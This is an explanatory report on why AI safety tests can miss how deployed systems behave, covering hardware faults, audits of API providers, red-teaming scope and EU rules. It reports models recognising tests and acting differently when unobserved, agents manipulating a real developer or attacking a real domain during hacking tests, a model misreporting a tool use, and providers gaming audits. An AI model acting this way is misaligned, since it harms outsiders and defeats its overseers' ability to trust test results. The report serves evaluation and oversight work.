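On 25 August a misconfiguration on one type of chip made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious errors in code. The third fault involved numerical precision. Some steps in choosing the next token used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes excluded. In late August Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to fix this and removed an older workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

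Anthropic says its benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial releases missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

The first fault would have been hard to see in an average score. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude normally gets 90 percent of a set of tasks right, but only 50 percent when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the overall score falls by 0.32 percentage points. A tester would need about 110,000 graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall that small, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With 16 percent affected, about 350 of each would be enough. If the tester could look at the misrouted requests alone, fewer than 20 would be enough. Testers should therefore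 break results down by server and hardware type.

Test results can also depend on where the tester buys access. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests. An outsider who tested Claude through Google that month would have had almost no chance of seeing the fault, even though the model had the same name everywhere.

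### A network attack with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports a result with mismatches of a different kind. It describes an attack on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute did not deliberately plant a weak route in Zero Energy, as it did in The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

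Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, a true success rate of at least 78 percent. That is a fairly precise answer, but only for the conditions of the test, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several that differ from an attack on a real company with the public product:

- The institute had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.
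- OpenAI supplied a version from before release, and told The Guardian that it later launched the model with tighter safeguards.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so in effect they started as intruders who already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

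The first four made breaking in easier than it would be in real use, so the result doesn't show that a customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company. Sol's failures are informative because it failed even with a head start and no safeguards. They aren't conclusive, though, because the institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

How much the missing safeguards matter depends on the user. OpenAI offers approved security specialists a more permissive version, with monitoring, and the test is closer to that version. A thief who stole the weights would face no safeguards. The institute also wanted to know what the model could do on its own, so switching the safeguards off was correct for that purpose. Its results support OpenAI's decision to rate the model Critical for hacking, the top level in the company's framework.

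The accidental head start is harder to justify, because nobody can separate the model's ability to break into the network from its ability to move around inside it. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version of the network.

### How an outsider can check which model is running

Companies or institutes disclosed most of these mismatches. Outsiders can also look for some, although they can see only a model's answers.

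Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated this as a statistical problem in *Model Equality Testing*. An auditor sends the same prompts to a commercial service and a reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. For their simulations, they collected about ten continuations, each up to 50 tokens long, from each source for each of 25 Wikipedia fragments in five languages.

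They score the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions where both have the same token. Their test then compares similarity within each set of answers to similarity between the sets:

D = (average within reference) + (average within service) − 2 × (average between the two)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, D should be close to zero. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree at 12, but a reference answer and a service answer agree at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To test whether 6 could be chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, deal them at random into two new piles, recalculate D, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random deals give a D that large, she concludes that the service is running something different.

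With samples of this size, the test detected rounding or watermarking at a median rate of 77.4 percent across the alterations tried. It was much weaker at detecting a mild form of rounding, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It could usually detect a little extra training, even when the training used computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. It always detected when a different model had been substituted, except between some models in the same family, where it succeeded about three quarters of the time.

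Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services run by nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged eleven services as differing from the weights Meta had released. Its false-alarm rate was 5 percent, so chance alone would have flagged one or two. Some services were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

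The differences could come from a watermark or an unusual setting that the provider added, and the answers could be just as good. But a safety test of Meta's original weights could not be relied on for those eleven services until somebody had checked them.

More recent methods account for providers who try to evade audits. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise an auditor's unusual prompts and send only those to the real model. It proposes using a small number of prompts that resemble ordinary use to avoid detection.

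A provider could also send only some customers' requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes this from harmless variation by measuring how improbable each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. An honest provider's undocumented temperature or system prompt shifts these measurements a little for all answers, whereas secretly using another model for one request in twenty produces a few very improbable answers among mostly normal ones. The method corrects for the overall shift, then counts the remaining improbable answers and raises an alarm if there are too many.

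*KBF* (2026) tests whether resellers that claim to pass customers' requests to a well-known model actually do so. It compares the limits of what the reseller's model knows with those of the official service. In tests on 16 services, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a service against itself. Those 16 checks are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 17 percent, which is high if the result is an accusation of fraud.

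All these methods need a reference to compare against. For an open model, the reference is the published weights, and for a reseller it is the official service. For a safety test of a closed model, it would have to be the version the testers had, which only they and the developer have seen. Testers could save a few hundred answers during their work and compare them with the public service's answers after launch. They would need to use the product's own system prompt and settings both times, and they could not tell from a difference which part had changed. Still, the check would take little work, and developers who knew about it would have a reason to announce late changes.

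A cryptographic proof could give stronger assurance. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes one exact set of weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that it computed the answer from those weights. Customers can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the calculation.

The obstacle is the extra computing that existing proof systems require of the company, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes as prohibitive for large models. Recent systems can produce proofs for about 86 to 174 tokens a minute on models far smaller than the leading ones, while a chatbot generates that many tokens in a few seconds. Checking a proof takes only seconds, so a company could perhaps prove a small random sample of its answers, provided it could not tell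 in advance which ones it would have to prove.

Researchers are also looking for guarantees that require fewer computing resources. Anchuri and colleagues propose lighter proofs, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adapts techniques designed to keep a user's data secret. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a customer use the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 while storing 179 megabytes, compared with the 140 gigabytes needed to run the model themselves.

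Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation inside it, so a company could prove that it used the right weights while running them behind weaker filters than the testers faced. The testers would also have to receive the commitment during the test. Otherwise, the proof would show only that the company is using some fixed model, which might not be the one they examined.

### Models that recognise a test

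A model that can tell when it is being tested can behave differently in deployment, even if the tested and deployed systems match in every part. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make test results too favorable, and comparing weights or settings would not reveal the problem.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used three methods to measure whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from ordinary use. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. They also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work. They compared ordinary ChatGPT conversations with tests for scheming (working covertly against the developer) and for reward hacking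 (earning a good grade without doing the task).

| Sign of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, calls it a test | 5.38% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being evaluated | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model's reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The first row shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests almost perfectly, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show whether the model thinks about being tested while it works. The second and third rows come closer to showing this, but they miss anything the model doesn't write down.

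A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the conversations it thinks are real and in none of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 99 percent of tests and mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.01 percent of tests and 0.95 percent of real conversations, a rate 95 times as high.

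Training can make a model more aware that it is being tested. A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* compared an early and a late checkpoint from one training run at OpenAI, and awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 percent of cases on one set of traps early in its final training and in 80 percent by the end. Those traps closely resembled ones used in the training. A developer that trains a model on its tests, or on close copies, therefore teaches it what a test looks like, and needs new tests to find out whether it also behaves well outside the tests it trained on.

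### Testing on real conversations

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. These rates serve as a forecast of the new model's behaviour after release. Once the model is released, the same graders repeat the count on real traffic, so anyone with the data can check the forecast.

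GPT-5.2 rarely classified the replayed conversations as tests. It did so for 5.12 percent of them, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations, and its rates on the other two measures were also low.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates of forbidden content were strongly correlated on a logarithmic scale (0.91, where 1 is perfect). When the rate of one kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, predicted it in 7 of the 13, about as many as guessing would.

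Replay did less well against a simple forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. Its advantage was mainly in categories where the rate had changed, where it was closer in 8 of 11. Forecasts are most useful in those categories, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be. Williams and colleagues fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release.

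The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the production system, such as tools that behaved differently in replay. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers work at OpenAI and had full access to its systems, but they still did not reproduce ChatGPT closely enough to avoid these errors.

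Tools are hard to copy because their results depend on files and websites that change. For programming agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past responses. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5 percent of the time, so it could not tell them apart. When the imitating model lacked these aids, the judge chose the imitation only 11.6 percent of the time.

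Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 released with the participants' consent. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations missed the true rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. An academic could therefore produce rough forecasts for any company's chatbot, but could learn little from old conversations about how people use agents today.

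Replaying old conversations can't replace having attackers search for failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million, and those conversations contain no requests that exploit a tool earlier models didn't have.

### The risks of testing on live systems

The surest way to match the production system is to test on it, with real tools and a real internet connection. The main objection is that a test of dangerous behaviour may trigger that behaviour and harm people who never agreed to take part.

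Several tests in the summer of 2026 reached real people and systems, mostly by accident. Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI ran 122 attempts by seven models on two simulated networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which tried to manipulate a real software developer, took 17 of the actions. The institute had deliberately switched off the filters on dangerous requests. Very difficult tasks seem to encourage this behaviour, but Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes the institute as finding that some agents did this even when they had instructions for solving the task properly.

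On 29 July a misconfigured hacking test by the company Irregular gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet. According to CyberScoop, the models found and exploited a real domain, mistakenly believing they were still in a test environment. Evaluation awareness usually makes models look safer in tests than they are in use, but here this belief may have made them more dangerous to outsiders, since attacking the target would have been allowed in a test.

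The obvious precaution is to cut off internet access, which, according to Thesis9, the UK institute did throughout the Zero Energy test. But customers' agents can browse the web, so tests without it leave out one of the parts of the product that matter most for agents.

A developer can consent to attacks on its own product, but it can't give a tester or a model permission to break into somebody else's website. Such unauthorised access is a crime in many countries, and existing laws were not written for cases where a model attacks without being told to.

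Tests on real conversations raise privacy concerns. OpenAI removes identifying details automatically and uses only conversations from people who allow it to use their data. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their forecasts may not hold for those. Privacy rules can also slow repairs. Anthropic's limits on which engineers may read users' conversations, and when, made its three server faults harder to diagnose.

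These objections apply to some live tests much more than others. Sending known jailbreaks to a public chatbot from the tester's own account puts almost nobody at risk, while running an agent on the open internet with its safeguards off might harm anyone it can reach. Live testing can be made acceptable, as regulators already have banks test their live systems under agreed rules, but the banks own the systems under attack. For agents, a good imitation of the internet is better until testers can reliably keep them inside it. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI described recent changes to the security of its own tests and said that work remained.

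### A worked validation plan

Suppose a company has tested a chatbot in staging and released it on 20 groups of servers that differ in hardware or location. It wants to know whether the staging results hold for the product. Four checks in the first week would cover most of the gaps described above.

| What to repeat | Sample | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with saved answers from the tested version | 25 prompts, 10 answers each, on every server group | A difference at the 5 percent level, twice in a row |
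| Jailbreaks that testers found and the company fixed | Every one, 10 tries each, from ordinary accounts | Any success |
| Tasks with known answers, 90 percent right in staging | 100 tasks on every server group | Fewer than 80 right |
| Rate of a known kind of misbehaviour, 20 per 100,000 replies in staging | 100,000 replies to users who allow it | 45 or more |

The first check is the test by Gao and colleagues. At the 5 percent significance level, it would flag about one in 20 healthy server groups each round, so the company should repeat it on any group it flags. The chance of two false alarms in a row on the same group is 0.25 percent. Requiring two positive results also makes the check less sensitive, because a fault that a single test catches 77 percent of the time will be caught twice in a row about 60 percent of the time.

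One try per jailbreak is too few, because a method that works one time in five would usually fail. With ten tries, the chance of missing it is 11 percent. The company expects no successes, so one is enough to raise an alarm. An outside tester who kept her own list could run this check without the company's help.

The third check is for faults like the ones at Anthropic. It raises an alarm when a server group gets fewer than 80 tasks right, which would happen to a healthy group less than once in a thousand rounds. A group whose accuracy had fallen to 50 percent would almost certainly trigger the alarm, even if it handled less than 1 percent of all traffic and the overall average had barely moved.

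The threshold of 45 in the last check comes from the usual formula for comparing two counts. If staging and production had the same true rate, the difference between the counts, divided by the square root of their sum, would exceed 3.1 about once in a thousand comparisons:

(45 − 20) / √(45 + 20) ≈ 3.1

With this rule, a company that checks 20 kinds of misbehaviour every week would get about one false alarm a year. The check would catch a tripling of the rate about 98 percent of the time, but a doubling only about a quarter of the time. With 500,000 replies on each side, the expected count is 100 and the threshold is 149, and the check would almost always catch a doubling.

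An alarm on real traffic can come from a change in the system or a change in how people use it. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often vary more from week to week under one model than they do when a new model replaces it. The company can separate the two explanations by replaying the same saved conversations through staging and production. If the rates still differ, the cause is in the system, and the company can find it by swapping one part at a time. If the rates agree, people are using the product in ways that the staging test did not include, and the test needs to cover them.

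The company should also read complaints. Users noticed Anthropic's faults before its evaluations detected them, and users also noticed the flattery in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. For the most serious failures, such as working instructions for a weapon, the company should treat a single confirmed case as an alarm. It also has to keep searching for these failures deliberately, because finding none in a sample of 100,000 replies would still be compatible with a rate of 3 per 100,000.

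## Who decides what is tested

A test can match the product in every part and still miss a serious fault if nobody asked the testers to look for it. What they look for depends on the scope agreed before the test begins, and in most tests before release, the developer has the most influence over that scope.

### The parts of a scope

The scope of a test sets the system and version, the harms that count, the kind of attacker, the permitted methods, the languages, the testers' access, the time allowed, the result that counts as a pass, and who may publish. Developers have started to agree on disclosing some of these. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods for eliciting abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. This list comes from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party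 evaluations* (2026). It does not include the harms that testers left out or the result that would have counted as a failure, though either can determine whether the system passes.

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that can issue refunds of up to $100 without human approval. The shop and its insurer both test the agent before launch.

| Part of the scope | The shop's test | The insurer's test |
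|---|---|---|
| System and version | Final version, on a copy of the order database | The same |
| Harm | A refund that the shop's policy forbids | The same |
| Attacker | A dishonest customer with one account | A gang that shares whatever works |
| Methods | Persuasion in the chat | Persuasion and forged documents |
| Languages | English | English, Spanish and Polish |
| Access | The chat window | The chat window and the agent's refund rules |
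| Time | 5 days | 15 days |
| Pass criterion | Under 1 percent of attempts succeed | No method works more than one time in ten |
| Publication | Shop only | Shop and insurer |

The shop's testers make 600 attempts and get 3 forbidden refunds, a rate of 0.5 percent, so the agent passes their test. If dishonest customers make 1,000 attempts a month, the shop can expect to lose at most about $500, which may be less than its human staff lose through mistakes. The insurer's testers find that a forged courier's letter, written in Spanish, gets a refund in 12 of 20 tries, so the agent fails their test. A gang that used the letter 1,000 times a month could take up to $60,000.

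Both scopes are defensible, because most dishonest customers are amateurs but gangs also exist. A reader who saw only "passed" for one test and "failed" for the other would think that one of them had gone wrong.

Changing the pass criterion can change the verdict even if the attacks stay the same. With 3 successes in 600 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3 percent, by a calculation like the rule of three. If the shop had required that upper limit to be below 1 percent, its results would have failed.

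Neither test covers honest customers whom the agent wrongly turns away. In fact, an agent that refused every refund would pass both.

### Where scopes come from

To decide what to test, the developer's staff usually start by listing who might misuse the system and what damage could follow, then have testers look for those harms. Many developers also write the most severe harms into a safety framework, a published policy that determines which tests every new model gets.

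Laws influence these frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the models it covers based on a California law and the EU AI Act. It applies to covered models that OpenAI has released. For the risk that a model gets around human oversight, it also applies to some that OpenAI uses only internally.

A law can also set the scope of testing directly, and a poor definition then affects everyone who has to comply. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an essay from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights organisation.

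Contracts usually limit what outsiders can test before a model's release. OpenAI gives outside laboratories more freedom than specialists who try out a model. The laboratories apply their own methods to a particular ability, such as hacking. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a robustness assessment because it checks whether a developer's conclusion holds under a different method. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked biologists to score how much each model would help a novice, using scenarios the biologists wrote themselves.

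Outsiders had the least say in what was tested for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI chose the question, which was whether a criminal could retrain the model to be dangerous. Few outsiders had the computing equipment for that experiment, so OpenAI sensibly ran it itself and invited outsiders to review the method and results over several weeks. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it rejected the others.

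The scope can also let testers choose some of what they test, as METR does within a single training run in its current assessment at OpenAI. Academics with ordinary subscriptions can choose any question they can answer using the public product.

### How OpenAI plans its outside campaigns

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* describes how the company plans a red-teaming campaign. Staff first decide which subjects matter and recruit people with knowledge of them. They choose which version of the model to provide, then write instructions and build or select an interface. After the testing, they sort the findings and turn some of them into automated tests.

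OpenAI's own teams usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early results and know how the model was trained. Outsiders can then narrow or broaden the list of subjects. Ideally, each subject comes with starting questions: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answers vary by product. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, hacking and the model's ability to act on its own, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

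Smaller decisions about the instructions, interface and model version also affect what testers find. OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions to testers exploring new risks, while a more structured campaign can specify the subjects, the imagined attackers and the format of the report. Testers are more likely to explore in a chat window than in a data-labelling form, which leads them through set tasks. They can discover new abilities in an early version of the model without safeguards, but that version may be awkward to use, and the findings may be out of date by launch.

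Open-ended red-teaming has found problems that a list of forbidden requests would probably have missed. When red-teamers tried GPT-4o's speech feature, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice in its answers without being asked. A tester checking whether it refused requests to clone voices might never have noticed. OpenAI used the red-team data to build safeguards and a test for departures from the approved voices.

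OpenAI also decides what counts as a problem. Its staff compare each finding with the company's policies, and if none applies, they decide whether to write a new one or change how the model should behave. The paper acknowledges that outsiders may disagree with the company about what is acceptable. It says red-teaming needs thresholds set by somebody outside the company, which would mean the developer no longer controls the whole pass criterion.

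OpenAI published a further document on 22 September 2026 that sets out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Its author, Lama Ahmad, also co-wrote the earlier paper. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the document builds on two definitions. A *safety claim* is a specific statement about a model's safety that can be tested against evidence, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A *safety case* combines such claims to argue that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity, and it has to state the remaining risk.

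One of the four areas is the safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and public use. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff kept to the safety case's conditions, and whether the training rewards deception or getting around restrictions. Another area is the safeguards. Assessors with a partial view of how these work would test whether they withstand jailbreaks and prevent the model from giving people new biological or hacking abilities. OpenAI also wants authorised, realistic tests of how its agents deal with access controls and monitoring.

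This plan addresses Cotra's complaint that companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough for an outsider to refute. But whoever writes the claims also decides what the assessment covers. If a safety case omits users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, an assessor can check every claim in it without considering those users. OpenAI says assessors should be able to "identify risks we may have missed", but they need time to do that beyond what they spend checking the claims.

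### What the EU Code requires

Europe has the most detailed official rules on these choices. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The final text of its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most capable general-purpose models.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a list of examples that includes public mental health, discrimination and privacy. The developer decides which of these qualify as systemic risks, so it has much more discretion over them than over the four named risks.

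Appendix 3 requires evaluators to match the skill of the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios, give the model tools that match its expected use, and test safeguards under attack. A developer therefore can't get a better result by assuming an unskilled attacker, although it does write the scenarios.

In addition to running internal tests, signatories must normally ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" for each systemic risk. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The Code allows two exemptions.

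A developer can skip external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The new model may score at most negligibly higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, and nothing else known about it may suggest a material increase in risk. The reference must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. An older model can therefore serve as the reference even if no outsider has ever evaluated it, provided the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

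This exemption should rarely help a company that releases a much more capable model, since the benchmark scores would rise. It is more useful for minor versions and smaller models, where it saves evaluators' time, which is scarce. Its weakness is that the developer runs the benchmarks and makes the comparison, though the developer has to justify the result to the EU's AI Office.

The second exemption applies if the developer searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that uses this exemption has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. A company whose terms put evaluators off could get the same exemption as one that searched in good faith, so the AI Office would need to check the terms offered.

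The Code also gives a guide to how long the tests themselves should take: "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". This period covers designing, running and analysing the tests, and applies to internal and external teams. The Code gives it only as an example of adequate time, so a developer could argue for less. Some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had less than a week in 2025, so four working weeks would still be a clear improvement.

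Outside evaluators must also get "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". The text mentions access to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers need permission to store or analyse what the evaluators type or the model's answers, which helps keep test questions private.

Two other rules give testers some room to look for harms that nobody listed. Evaluations must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The Code doesn't set a minimum amount of this testing, which is meant to improve understanding of a risk the developer has already identified. After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly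 safe. The developer publishes the criteria for choosing these evaluators.

### Assurance levels

An audit's scope also limits how confident a reader can be in the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that auditors can state how much they examined and what they could have missed.

| Level | Length | What auditors examine | What they could still miss |
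|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, with filters on and off, plus some documents and key staff | Abilities that are hard to elicit, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | One or more systems in more depth, training and test logs, decision records, staff across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample, long-running concealment |
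| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word. After three weeks, they might report finding no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They might repeat the company's tests and confirm that it followed its own rules for the release, and they would check that the audited model is the one in use. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to convince even a reader who assumes the company is actively cheating, as a government might when it checks compliance with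 a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for leading developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for those with the most capable models. In January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper two levels.

The levels help prevent readers from reading too much into a clean report, but they measure how thoroughly auditors looked, not which harms they looked for. An AAL-2 audit of hacking risks would not show whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Brundage and colleagues want audits as a whole to cover four kinds of risk, including social effects such as addiction, though a single audit may focus on one. They also want auditors to set their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge, rather than only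 confirm a company's chosen tests.

### What the tests leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* gives the best evidence on how developers' coverage of social impacts differs from outsiders'. It compares later sources, mostly from outsiders, with 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. It scores both on their coverage of bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups of people, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

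Developers' reports on these subjects were sparse and often superficial, and coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers could report with authority on where their data came from, what a model had cost, what infrastructure it used, or how content moderators worked. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped people adopt the product or a rule required them.

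The comparison covers only published results, so a developer that tested for bias and kept the results private would look the same as one that never tested. The researchers also left out joint evaluations by organisations such as METR and UK AISI, because these concentrate on other dangers, such as biological weapons. The outsiders with the deepest access mostly study catastrophic risks, while those who study everyday social harms mostly use the public product.

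Developers' safety frameworks are narrow too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI. Nine of the 12 track two to four kinds of risk, and most don't explain why they left others out. Cohere, an exception, argues that studies of whether a model could replicate itself are too immature to rely on.

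No company scored above 10 percent for commitments to find unknown risks through open-ended red-teaming. A score of 0 means the company's framework does not mention the subject, and 10 percent means the framework barely acknowledges it. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions tests for "emerging risks", but none describes a process for finding them.

These scores reflect only what companies promise, because Stelling and colleagues assessed the companies' frameworks and not their practice. OpenAI does run open-ended campaigns, as its own paper describes, and Anthropic described similar work in 2022, but neither company got credit for it. The scores also cover a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Still, when a release is late, a company can easily drop a practice that no policy requires, and outsiders can't point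 to a broken commitment.

### Who should choose

The case for letting developers choose what is tested is that they know which parts of a system are new, which safeguards they had to build in a hurry and which problems earlier tests found. An outsider without this information may spend a week rediscovering a problem the company is already fixing. Outsiders may also choose the questions that suit their skills or are likely to attract the most attention.

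A developer can share what it knows without deciding what gets tested. It could give the testers its list of suspected weak points and earlier findings, and let them decide how to use it. The testers would still get most of the benefit of the developer's knowledge, though the developer could leave things off the list.

The case for outside assessors is strongest for harms to people who are neither the developer nor its customers, since the company has less reason to look for those harms. In an essay co-written by Miranda Bogen, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A company could truthfully say that independent experts had assessed its model even if it had chosen a scope that avoided the worst problems. In an earlier talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing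 Ecosystem* (2025), Bogen classified assessments by how broad they are and how independent the assessor is, and argued that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance" that looks rigorous but ignores real risks.

Making every test broad would create a different problem, because the team would have less time for each area. Suppose a team has 120 hours to test a system that has one weakness in each of 12 areas. Each hour of work in an area has the same chance of finding its weakness, and finding it takes 40 hours on average. If the team spends all its time on one area, it has a 95 percent chance of finding the weakness there. If it spends 10 hours on each area, that chance falls to 22 percent, but it will find two or three weaknesses in total on average. The broad search is better for learning where a system needs work, but far worse for supporting a claim that one particular danger is low, because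 it would miss a real weakness in that area 78 percent of the time.

One remedy is to agree most of the scope in advance and reserve some time for the tester's own questions. If the team reserves 24 of its 120 hours, its chance of finding the weakness in the main area falls only from 95 to 91 percent. Those 24 hours would give it a 45 percent chance of detecting an equally hard-to-find weakness in an area the agreed scope left out. The loss in the main area is small because the last hours of a long search add little. It is larger in a short test, so the testers might reasonably choose a smaller reserve.

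The contract should give testers the same access during the reserved hours as during the rest of the test. The developer should be able to refuse a question only if the work would be illegal or dangerous. The report should state how many of the reserved hours the testers used and list any questions the developer refused. Otherwise a company could agree to the reserved hours and then refuse every awkward question.

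A reserve also works only if the testers think of something new. The biosafety specialists who tested ChatGPT Agent, for example, might have spent a free day looking in the same places again. For the refund agent, someone who has worked at a complaints desk would be a better choice than another fraud expert, because they would probably think to test it with requests from honest customers.

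## How test results decide a release

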